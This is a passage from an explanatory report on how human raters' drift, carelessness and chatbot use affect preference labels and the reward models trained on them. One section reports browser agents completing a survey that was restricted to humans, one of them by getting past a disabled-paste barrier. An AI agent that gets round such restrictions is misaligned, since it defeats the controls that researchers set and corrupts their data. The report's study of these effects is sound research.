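| Raters learn the task | Usually rises | Usually rises | More, mostly toward an expert's choices |

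If everyone's choices shift in the week the guidelines are revised, the revision is the likely cause. Forgetting should shift the choices of experienced raters but not of people who have just read the guidelines. An expert still has to look at the labels that changed, because careless raters who start choosing by response length will also shift in one direction.

Raters' standards can change even as their agreement improves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Their first scores were almost unrelated to each other's, but their second scores had a correlation of 0.68. Each rater's second scores correlated less with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42), which suggests that the two had moved toward a common standard. Chance probably explains part of the improvement, because the 250 texts included a group on which the first scores were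 more than 50 points apart, and such extreme disagreements tend to shrink when texts are scored again.

### Close calls and changed standards

Raters often change a label without changing their standards. If a rater finds two answers almost equally good and chooses the first 55% of the time, two separate judgments of that pair will differ about half the time.

The direction in which a rater's choices change helps to distinguish close calls from a new standard. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs in March, choosing the longer answer in 50 of them, and judges the same pairs again in June.

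| | Switched to the shorter answer | Switched to the longer answer | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many close calls | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Stricter about padding | 35 | 5 | 60 |

Self-consistency is 60% in both cases, but chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 35 to 5.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of writing style. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers, mainly as "annoying" or "legitimate". They worked in two batches on different days, and 40 early items in each batch were repeated later in that batch. One rater gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying", while the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Most of the other changes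 were between "legitimate" and "unsure", as you would expect from close calls.

The second rater became harsher between batches, finding 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The first rater's figure stayed at about 11.5%. The hidden repeats couldn't measure this shift, because each repeat was in the same batch as its original. To test for it, the researchers would have had to mix items from the first batch into the second. The shift might be due to chance, since the overall trend in that rater's labels fell just short of statistical significance, or to the researchers having analyzed the first batch before labeling the second.

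Close calls may also explain many of the changed judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people rejudged pairs of AI answers after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (34 of 46 pairs) than when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29), although with so few pairs the difference could be chance. A second judgment of "about the same" also counted as a change. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out the harder comparisons.

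*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found that people labeling hate speech agreed with their own earlier labels less as time passed, according to Markiewicz and colleagues. Some parts of a judgment may be more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. A rater might likewise notice the same false claim in March and June but give it more weight in June. The study had only one reader, so we can't tell how common this pattern is.

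### Rising expectations of AI

The largest study of drift in judgments of AI answers, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), used votes from unpaid volunteers on the website Chatbot Arena. The volunteers compare answers from two unnamed models, then choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study analyzed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair.

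People's choices between the two answers were steadier. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. It had fallen in the first months of the data, but those months had few votes.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold. Suppose a voter scores two answers 60 and 70, accepts anything above 65, and so picks the second. If the voter later requires 75, they judge both answers bad, even though the second is still better. Closer scrutiny could have the same effect by lowering both scores, and the votes fit either explanation.

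New voters explain only part of the trend. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month among repeat voters, whom the researchers identified by network address. The later people joined, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make people harsher in the next, so brief contrast effects don't seem to explain the trend. People's prompts also changed over time, but adjusting for language, difficulty and conversation length reduced the trend only to 1.57 points.

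The researchers also showed how fixed references can remove drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's trend. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same with paid raters. If raters reject 20% of a model's answers in January and 30% in June, but their rejection rate for saved reference answers rises by nine points over the same period, only one point of the ten-point increase is specific to the model.

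These results suggest that preference labels drift less than judgments of whether an answer is good enough. Paid raters might also drift less than volunteers because they have guidelines and reviewers. Developers should be more careful with ratings such as "acceptable", since the same word may describe a better answer in June than in January.

Preference labels from one period can be poor predictors of later ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds of chatbot training in which reward models correctly predicted preferences in later batches only about 50% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch improved once the training data included it. The raters' standards may have changed, but each batch also contained new conversations, so the cause is unclear from the accuracy figures alone.

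### Evidence of stable work over months

Some workers stay consistent for a long time. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* followed workers on three Mechanical Turk tasks: describing parts of images, writing questions and answers about images, and checking whether those questions and answers were right. Its accuracy figures cover people who completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Period | All workers | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
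|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 9 months | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 3 months | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3 months | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of other workers, so it could miss a drift that all workers shared. However, when new workers judged a sample of 15,000 items six months later, their majority verdicts matched the original ones 99.3% of the time.

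Workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster without losing accuracy. In the two writing tasks, a few workers (7% and 2%) fell back on generic phrases that would fit almost any image. These phrases were still correct, so the accuracy figures didn't reflect the loss of effort.

The accuracy figures exclude people who got worse and left before their hundredth task. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or lenient standard for accepting their work. Average accuracy was 93% to 95% under both, so workers with the lenient standard didn't cut their effort to match it. But of the 267 workers who had the strict standard and could see their scores, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it. A vendor with a strict standard may therefore have accurate raters because the less accurate ones have left.

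The working conditions were also unusually stable. The tasks were priced at about $6 an hour, and workers had up to two and a half hours to finish a task that took about four minutes. Whether a statement matches an image usually has a clear answer, whereas a rater comparing two chatbot answers must decide how much a false claim or a rude tone should matter. The experiment is good evidence that repetition alone doesn't necessarily ruin simple work, but it can't rule out drift in preferences.

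Raters can learn more during more subjective tasks. Markiewicz and colleagues had 25 people identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the first 30 again. On the repeated texts, people kept about 65% of their original labels. In many of the changes, they replaced a broad category with a more specific one. They also became faster and more confident.

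Agreement between raters rose slightly among experts but not among the others, and the overall change could be due to chance. A language model given 30 labeled examples scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, where 1 is a perfect match with the test labels. The same people had made the test labels in the middle of the project, after a session to clarify the task. The later labels may have produced a higher score because they were better, or because they followed the same conventions as the test labels.

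### Turnover, unstable projects and changing pay

Turnover can change the accuracy of a project's labels even if no individual rater's accuracy changes. Suppose ten raters are right 90% of the time and ten are right 80% of the time, for an average of 85%. If six of the more accurate raters leave, the average falls to 83%. Tracking each person's results on reference pairs would show that nobody had become less accurate.

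New raters can also bring different standards. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raters agreed on whether a text was stigmatizing in 66% of cases overall, but in only 39% in the round when a new rater joined. The new rater's agreement with the two experienced raters was barely above chance. The experienced raters might have understood the task better, or they might have developed a shared habit that the new rater lacked.

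Short projects probably make these problems worse. A rater who moves to new guidelines every few weeks has little time to learn any of them and may carry old rules into the next project. If the vendor also replaces the raters, it can't compare the same person's earlier and later labels. On long projects, raters may instead settle into shared habits that no new person questions.

The effect of pay changes on drift is largely unknown. After Mercor cut pay from $21 to $16 an hour, some workers may have put in less effort while others left, but no published measurements separate these two effects. In Herbst's typing experiment, the hourly offer affected who took the job, but a later raise had no detectable effect on output. That experiment lasted only five minutes and tested a raise, so it is weak evidence about how raters respond to a pay cut after months of work.

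No published study appears to have tracked how paid raters judge a fixed set of AI answer pairs over months while pay or turnover changed. A vendor planning to change its rates could do so on a randomly chosen date for each rater and have everyone judge the same reference pairs before and after. To detect a fall in self-consistency from 80% to 70%, it would need roughly 300 repeated comparisons before the change and 300 after. At 12 minutes each and $15 an hour, the 600 comparisons would cost about $1,800. The vendor should also offer departing raters pay to judge the reference pairs once more, because the results would otherwise cover only raters who stayed.

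## Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

A rater can avoid judging a comparison by pasting the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and asking which answer is better. If the task requires a written justification, the chatbot can write that too.

### What the rater gains

Suppose a vendor pays $4 for a comparison with a short justification. The rater needs 12 minutes to judge the answers carefully or 4 to skim them. Writing the justification takes another 4 minutes either way. With a chatbot, the whole task takes about 2 minutes.

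| How the rater works | Minutes per task | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully and writes the justification | 16 | $15 |
| Skims and writes the justification | 8 | $30 |
| Skims and has a chatbot write the justification | 5 | $48 |
| Has a chatbot do both | 2 | $120 |

Requiring a justification should make skimming less attractive, because writing it takes just as long whether or not the rater skims. Here skimming doubles the wage, but without the justification it would triple it. A chatbot removes that protection by writing the justification too. If a task asks only for a click, guessing is faster than using a chatbot, but the chatbot's choices will look more sensible, so a rater who uses one is more likely to pass golden questions and agree with colleagues.

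A tight timer can lead raters to use a chatbot even when they are willing to do the work themselves. If the software allows six minutes for this task, even a rater who skims and then writes the justification will run out of time.

Raters paid by the hour with no target to meet have less to gain from using a chatbot, though they could use the free time for a second job. A journalist told Nieman Lab that most of her projects on Outlier paid $17 to $20 an hour, so a rater doing two such jobs at once might earn double that.

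Using a chatbot can also help raters keep their jobs when they have a productivity target. Suppose the target is an average of 8 minutes per task, and a task takes 16 minutes to do carefully or 2 minutes with a chatbot. A rater who does a share η of the tasks carefully and gives the rest to a chatbot averages 16η + 2(1 − η) minutes per task, so they can do up to 43% of the tasks carefully and still meet the target. A rater who skims the rest instead can't do any carefully, because skimming and writing already take 8 minutes per task. Some conscientious raters might use a chatbot on a few tasks to make time for the others.

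### How common it is

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of chatbot use among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They expected each summary to take four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who used a chatbot to finish in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

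GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, identified only six of ten test summaries by ChatGPT, so the researchers trained their own detector on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries they had held back for testing. It then rated 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The estimate that 33% to 46% of workers used AI comes from these two figures.

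Keystroke records supported the result, since the detector classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. The sample was small, however, so the margins of error are wide, at 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and 31% to 61% for the higher one. In a follow-up with 168 people on Prolific in July 2023, the estimates were 33% to 35% (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*).

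Later figures vary much more. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI. This applied to 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, though both groups took the same survey for the same pay. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related network addresses, so some may have been working together.

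Researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers often notice AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

None of these estimates covers people who compare AI answers. A chatbot saves more work on a summary, which takes minutes to write, than on a task that needs only a click. On the other hand, far more people use chatbots now than in 2023.

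The link between chatbot use and pay or deadlines also lacks a direct test. When Xu and Malkin doubled both the length of their survey and the payment, they suspected 2% of participants of using AI, compared with 8% in the shorter survey, but the difference could be due to chance. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference could also be due to chance. The comparison is also largely between two platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with eight of the other 153 participants. Some people may also have left the survey open while they did other work.

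### Requests and obstacles

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested countermeasures on 720 people on Prolific, randomly assigning them to different instructions and obstacles. The table shows the estimated share of AI use in six of the nine groups.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

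Combining a request with an obstacle worked best, but about one person in six still used AI. Just asking people to use their own words had little effect. The direct request also had a drawback, because people who received it and wrote their own summaries kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of 50 who weren't asked, a difference that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. A new problem also appeared, with 29% of participants giving useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Disabling pasting doesn't make unwilling workers careful, and it removes the record of pasting that could reveal AI use.

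Browser agents, AI systems that operate web pages, can get around some of these obstacles. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin found that Claude's agent could complete the survey with pasting disabled because it entered text another way. When the survey included a request for human answers only, Claude's agent refused in all 30 trials, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. Gemini's agent refused every version of the survey. A request in the instructions may therefore stop some agents that a technical barrier would not, though newer agents may behave differently.

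### The dismissals of September 2026

Contractors who train OpenAI's models have been fired for using AI, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on September 22. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects. Two of them said people had been fired for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". According to one document, projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, but Cox does not say how many were fired.

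It is also unclear how many of those dismissed were giving preference labels, though OpenAI does use contractors for similar work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of people who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Some of these assignments pay more than $50 an hour, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026).

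Other contractors check the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even for translation. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and must not tell raters why they are under suspicion, because that would help raters hide their AI use.

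Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

One contractor showed Cox a termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job, which sounds more like boredom than deadline pressure. Cox doesn't report the dismissed contractors' pay or time limits, so we can't tell whether either contributed. A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, which probably produced worse labels than a chatbot would have.

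### Why agreement stops being a sign of care

When a rater lets a chatbot choose the answer, the label records the chatbot's preference. If the rater skims, makes the choice and has the chatbot write only the justification, the label still contains the errors caused by rushing. The chatbot's convincing explanation then makes those errors harder to spot for a reviewer who relies on it.

Xu and Malkin's survey may contain an example of this second pattern. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried passed it. The researchers think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The difference between the two platforms could also explain part of the gap.

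Labels can look more consistent when raters copy their choices from a chatbot. Suppose some raters judge carefully and the rest copy the same chatbot. In each pair, 80% of careful people prefer the same answer, and the chatbot sides with that majority on three pairs out of four. The chatbot always makes the same choice on a given pair, so the raters who copy it agree with each other even when it goes against the majority.

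| Share of labels copied | Agreement between two raters | Labels for the majority's answer where the chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 56% |
| 60% | 78% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Copying a chatbot's answer on 30% of the comparisons slightly raises the raters' agreement with each other. Flipping a coin on the same share would have lowered it to 59%, which might have alerted the vendor to a problem. Once raters copy more than 37.5% of their labels, the chatbot's choice wins the majority even where careful people prefer the other response. Checking whether raters repeat their own choices doesn't help much to detect copying either, since a chatbot will often make the same choice when it sees a pair again.

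Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, measured how well one set of labels can be used to predict another in MultiPref's comparisons of AI answers. By this measure, GPT-4's labels had more in common with a human rater's than two experts' labels had with each other, so a rater who copied GPT-4 could appear more reliable than an expert.

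One remedy is to measure how much raters agree beyond what the chatbot's choices explain. The developer has a chatbot label each pair of responses, then groups the pairs by the chatbot's label. Within each group, a rater earns credit for matching a colleague's label on the same pair and loses credit for matching that colleague's label on a different pair. Someone who copies the chatbot gives every pair in the group the same label, so the credits and penalties cancel out. Careful raters notice the same differences between pairs, so they agree more often on the same pair than on different ones and end up with positive scores.

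To test the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the raters in the data with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or mostly gave the most common label. They then measured how often each method ranked an original rater above a cheat. Ranking at random would give 50%. Simple agreement averaged 65%, but fell to 40% or less in the worst tenth of the simulated groups. The new method averaged 85% and stayed above 77% in nine groups out of ten.

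The check works less well if the developer uses a different chatbot from the one the raters used, because the two chatbots may share preferences that the check doesn't remove. It also depends on the cheating being fairly simple. A rater who reads both answers and then combines their own view with the chatbot's is much harder to detect.

### False accusations

Even a fairly accurate reviewer will accuse many innocent people if most raters follow the rules. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use a chatbot, and a reviewer catches 80 of them but wrongly accuses 5% of the other 900. Then 45 of the 125 accused raters, more than a third, are innocent.

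The usual signs of chatbot use are ambiguous, because some people write with em dashes and experts often work fast. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers read the survey answers and judged which looked AI-written. One in five of the people they suspected had neither admitted using AI nor shown suspicious copying and pasting. A reviewer has even less evidence when a preference label comes without a justification.

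Workers accused of using AI can still lose income. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed AI use. Of these, 17 had rejected work over it and 17 had blocked workers. They most often relied on writing style and unusual speed as signs of AI use. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalizing people on such unreliable evidence is an ethical problem and discards valid data.

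Keeping the reasons secret, as the OpenAI project's instructions require, makes cheating harder to hide but also prevents an innocent rater from answering the charge. Before deciding, a vendor could ask a suspected rater to explain a few recent comparisons. A rater who read the answers should be able to explain at least some of the choices, and the vendor wouldn't have to reveal which signs the reviewer looks for.

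### Allowing AI help openly

Veselovsky and colleagues caution against treating all AI use as cheating. In their Prolific experiment, the summaries that seemed AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the others. The summaries that seemed AI-written were also more alike, which matters if the buyer wants to know how different people would do the task.

In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 120 researchers answered a question about acceptable AI use. Half would allow some AI help, most often to correct grammar. Others mentioned factual tasks, or having people check an AI draft. Only 14 said AI use was never acceptable.

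Preference labeling mixes factual questions with matters of taste. A chatbot that finds the relevant tax rule can help a rater judge the student loan answers, and open assistance with fact-checking has improved accuracy in at least one experiment. But a chatbot's verdict can't replace a rater's when the developer wants to know which answer people prefer, and the developer could buy chatbot verdicts directly for much less than a rater's wage.

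A vendor could have raters record a choice before seeing any AI advice, let them change it afterward, and keep both labels. This would show how often the advice changes choices, but not whether it improves them. The vendor could also give a randomly chosen group of raters no advice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used such a control group in a different labeling task, while the other participants saw labels suggested by a language model in one of three formats.

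Permission removes the need to hide AI use, but not the reward for leaving the whole judgment to a chatbot.

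## How careless labels change the reward model

Random guesses, shortcuts and copied judgments look alike in a dataset of preference labels. The harm to a reward model depends mostly on whether the errors favor one kind of answer.

### Random errors weaken the signal

In the careful-share model, the recorded preference rate is q = ηp + (1 − η)/2. The strength of a preference is easier to see as its distance from an even split, 2p − 1, which is 0 when opinion is evenly divided and 1 when everyone agrees. Substituting q for p gives

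2q − 1 = η(2p − 1)

Coin flips therefore shrink the signal by the factor η. With p = 0.8 and η = 0.7, it falls from 0.6 to 0.42. A developer who knew η could divide by it to recover the original preference, but this would also multiply the sampling error by 1/η. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the same precision takes about 1/η² times as many labels, which is roughly double at η = 0.7 and four times at η = 0.5. Lopsided pairs need a larger increase (2.6 times as many labels at p = 0.8 and η = 0.7), because careful labels on such pairs vary little to begin with.

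The better answer in each pair still gets most of the labels, but the ranking of several answers is only guaranteed to be correct if raters are equally careless about all of them. Suppose 55% of careful raters prefer answer A to B, 92% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A is very long, so raters judge only half of its comparisons carefully and guess at random on the rest, but they judge B against C with full care. Then 52.5% of labels favor A over B, 71% favor A over C, and 90% favor B over C. The right answer still wins each pair, but the reward model must give each answer a single score, and if each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting scores put B ahead of A by about 0.2.

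Uneven error of this kind is realistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference data contains more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

### A shortcut becomes a bonus

The careless 30% of labels might always go to the longer answer rather than being chosen at random. If 80% of careful people prefer the better answer, the share of all labels it receives then depends on whether it is the longer one.

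| | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate for the better answer | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Score difference that fits this rate | 1.82 | 0.24 |
| Score difference from careful labels | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A reward model can fit both columns by adding a bonus for length to its score for quality. The quality lead plus the length bonus is 1.82 in the first column, and the quality lead minus the bonus is 0.24 in the second, so the quality lead is 1.03 and the length bonus is 0.79. The model has learned to reward length and undervalues quality by about a quarter.

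The better answer still gets most of the labels here, but it wouldn't if a smaller majority of careful people preferred it. The longer answer gets most of the labels whenever ηp is below one half, so at η = 0.7 a shorter answer needs the support of more than 71% of careful people to get most of them.

Collecting more labels narrows the estimate of the length bonus around the wrong value. With 200 labels, half of each kind, the 95% range runs from 0.44 to 1.13. With 20,000, it runs from 0.75 to 0.82, so its lower end is further from the correct value, zero.

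Methods that correct for random error don't help either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. It assumes each label has a known chance ε of being flipped, and divides by 1 − 2ε to undo the shrinkage. A coin flip is wrong half the time, so η = 0.7 corresponds to ε = 0.15, and 1 − 2ε equals η. Applied to recorded rates, the correction is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). It correctly turns the coin-flip rate of 0.71 back into 0.80, but it turns the two rates in the table into 1.01 and 0.59. The first is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1, and the gap between the two has grown.

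### When raters err together

Raters at one vendor often share a timer and a pay rate, and sometimes an item order. If the timer is too short for the longest comparisons, they all run out of time on the same ones, and if the pay makes long comparisons unprofitable, they all have the same reason to skim them. The table shows how this affects two common safeguards. It assumes that 80% of careful people prefer the better answer and that the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs.

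| Raters' behavior | Two raters agree | Majority of five picks the better answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 68% | 94% |
| Flip a coin on 30% of pairs | 59% | 85% |
| Choose the longer answer on 30% of pairs, each rater on different ones | 63% | 61% |
| Choose the longer answer on the same 30% of pairs | 78% | 66% |

A majority vote among five raters corrects most random answers, but it can't correct for a habit they all share, even when they fall back on it on different pairs. When they fall back on it on the same pairs, the majority vote does slightly better than in the third row, but the raters agree with each other more often than careful raters would, as do raters who copy the same chatbot.

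Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing the reward model on held-out labels has the same weakness if those labels come from the same raters. Suppose that only 60% of careful people prefer the better answer in each pair, and that raters again choose the longer answer on 30% of pairs. A reward model that always picks the longer answer will match 65% of the test labels, while one that always picks the better answer will match 57%, so a developer relying on the test would keep the wrong model.

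### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk develop the idea of shared error into a general hypothesis, published in September 2026. The usual model gives each answer one score. They let the score depend on the rater's state s, meaning the rater's mood, attention and self-control during the work. The chance of preferring answer 1 in state s is the logistic function of r₁(s) − r₂(s), and the reward model learns from the average of these chances over all the states in which raters worked. If a share f of the labels comes from a shifted state that changes the preference rate by δ, the recorded rate becomes

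p + fδ

The shift fδ remains even if raters are independent of each other. Correlation between raters makes estimates less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research for raters who work in groups of n, where ρ measures how alike the raters in a group are. Dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, 1,000 raters give as much information as about 48 independent ones. An estimate near 50% would then have a margin of error of 14 percentage points instead of 3, so a developer could easily overlook a shift of a few points. Nobody has measured ρ for preference labels, and 0.1 is only an illustration.

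The state they have in mind is distress. They predict that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings at once and without conditions. This leads to five predictions:

- The preference grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing content.
- The trained assistant shows the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
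- Assistants trained by raters with different working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected assistants offer much more validation than practical suggestions.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as mentions of suicide, they engage supportively more often and give fewer stock refusals.

Only the first prediction is about the raters, and testing it would require vendors' private records. The others are about the assistant's behavior, which could have many causes. For example, the company may have wanted a warm assistant.

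Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of the effect. They propose an audit, starting with a pilot that would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. It couldn't link that style to working conditions, and in any case GPT-4o, an AI model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3.

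The mixture itself doesn't depend on distress, and haste may be the easier state to study, because vendors already record time per task.

### Experiments with random errors

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and to hold conversations. They took a much larger reward model's preferences as correct and added random errors at rates from 5% to 50%. Below an error rate of 30%, each further 10 points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45%.

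The remaining signal, 1 − 2ε, helps explain why the damage accelerates as the error rate rises. Going from 10% to 20% errors removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. At 40%, a developer would need about 25 times as many labels to make up the loss, but Gao and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed. If the errors come from coin flips, a 40% error rate means η = 0.2, so a workforce would have to be very careless to reach the steep part of the curve.

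In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two sizes of reward model on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers after swapping some of the labels at random. The average score gap between the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger. Accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, hardly changed. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, although the model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Evidently, newly correct choices offset most of the new errors.

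Random errors also made the smaller model more dependent on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, even though the swaps were unrelated to length. A likely reason is that length is an easy pattern to learn and remains detectable when errors obscure subtler ones, so raters who choose at random could increase a model's reliance on it.

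It also matters which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score leads (the close pairs) or the 30% with the largest (the clear pairs). Reversing the close pairs changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. These figures probably overstate the harm from inattention, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a rater who guesses gets half of them right. Gao and colleagues also tested errors that were more common on close pairs, but kept the error rate at or below the 50% that guessing would produce. They found these errors no worse than errors spread evenly.

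Raters are unlikely to catch wrong labels themselves. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and then explain some of their choices. In four comparisons per person, he secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed the switch 91% of the time, and many praised the rejected answer. Asking for a written justification would do little to correct a hasty misclick.

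### Experiments with directional errors

Some systematic errors are harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in how the ratings used the scale made no meaningful difference. Such a shift doesn't depend on what an answer contains, so the reward model can't link it to any feature of the answer. In the same paper, a reward model trained with 25% random label errors scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test where guessing gives about 0.5, and did worst on hard conversations and reasoning.

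Labeling errors that correlate with a feature of the answers, such as formatting, can affect the reward model even when they are rare. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed all answers with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, always labeling the formatted one as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

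| Formatted pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Five hundred hurried labels would not necessarily have the same effect. The added pairs differed only in formatting, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, and the remaining data contained no examples of formatted answers losing. In ordinary comparisons, the longer or better-formatted answer also differs in content, and careful raters sometimes reject it.

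Deleting the suspect pairs worked poorly. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists from an ordinary dataset, they lost 57% of the data, and the reward model judged answers less accurately. Training the model to produce separate scores for quality and formatting, then discarding the formatting score, worked better.

Reward models can also turn a mild preference in the labels into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models trained on the same public data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time. When the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add structure and change little else, the reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time. Part of this increase arises because a model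 that always picks the higher-scoring answer ignores the size of the lead. A label rate of 65.5% corresponds to a score lead of 0.64, which is enough for the model to pick the structured answer every time if nothing else differs.

The models also came closest to people's own preferences on structure in the rewritten pairs, so some of their preference for structure reflects human taste. Jargon is a clearer case of error. In the labels, the answer with more jargon was preferred only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on over half of the rewritten jargon pairs.

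### Amplification in training

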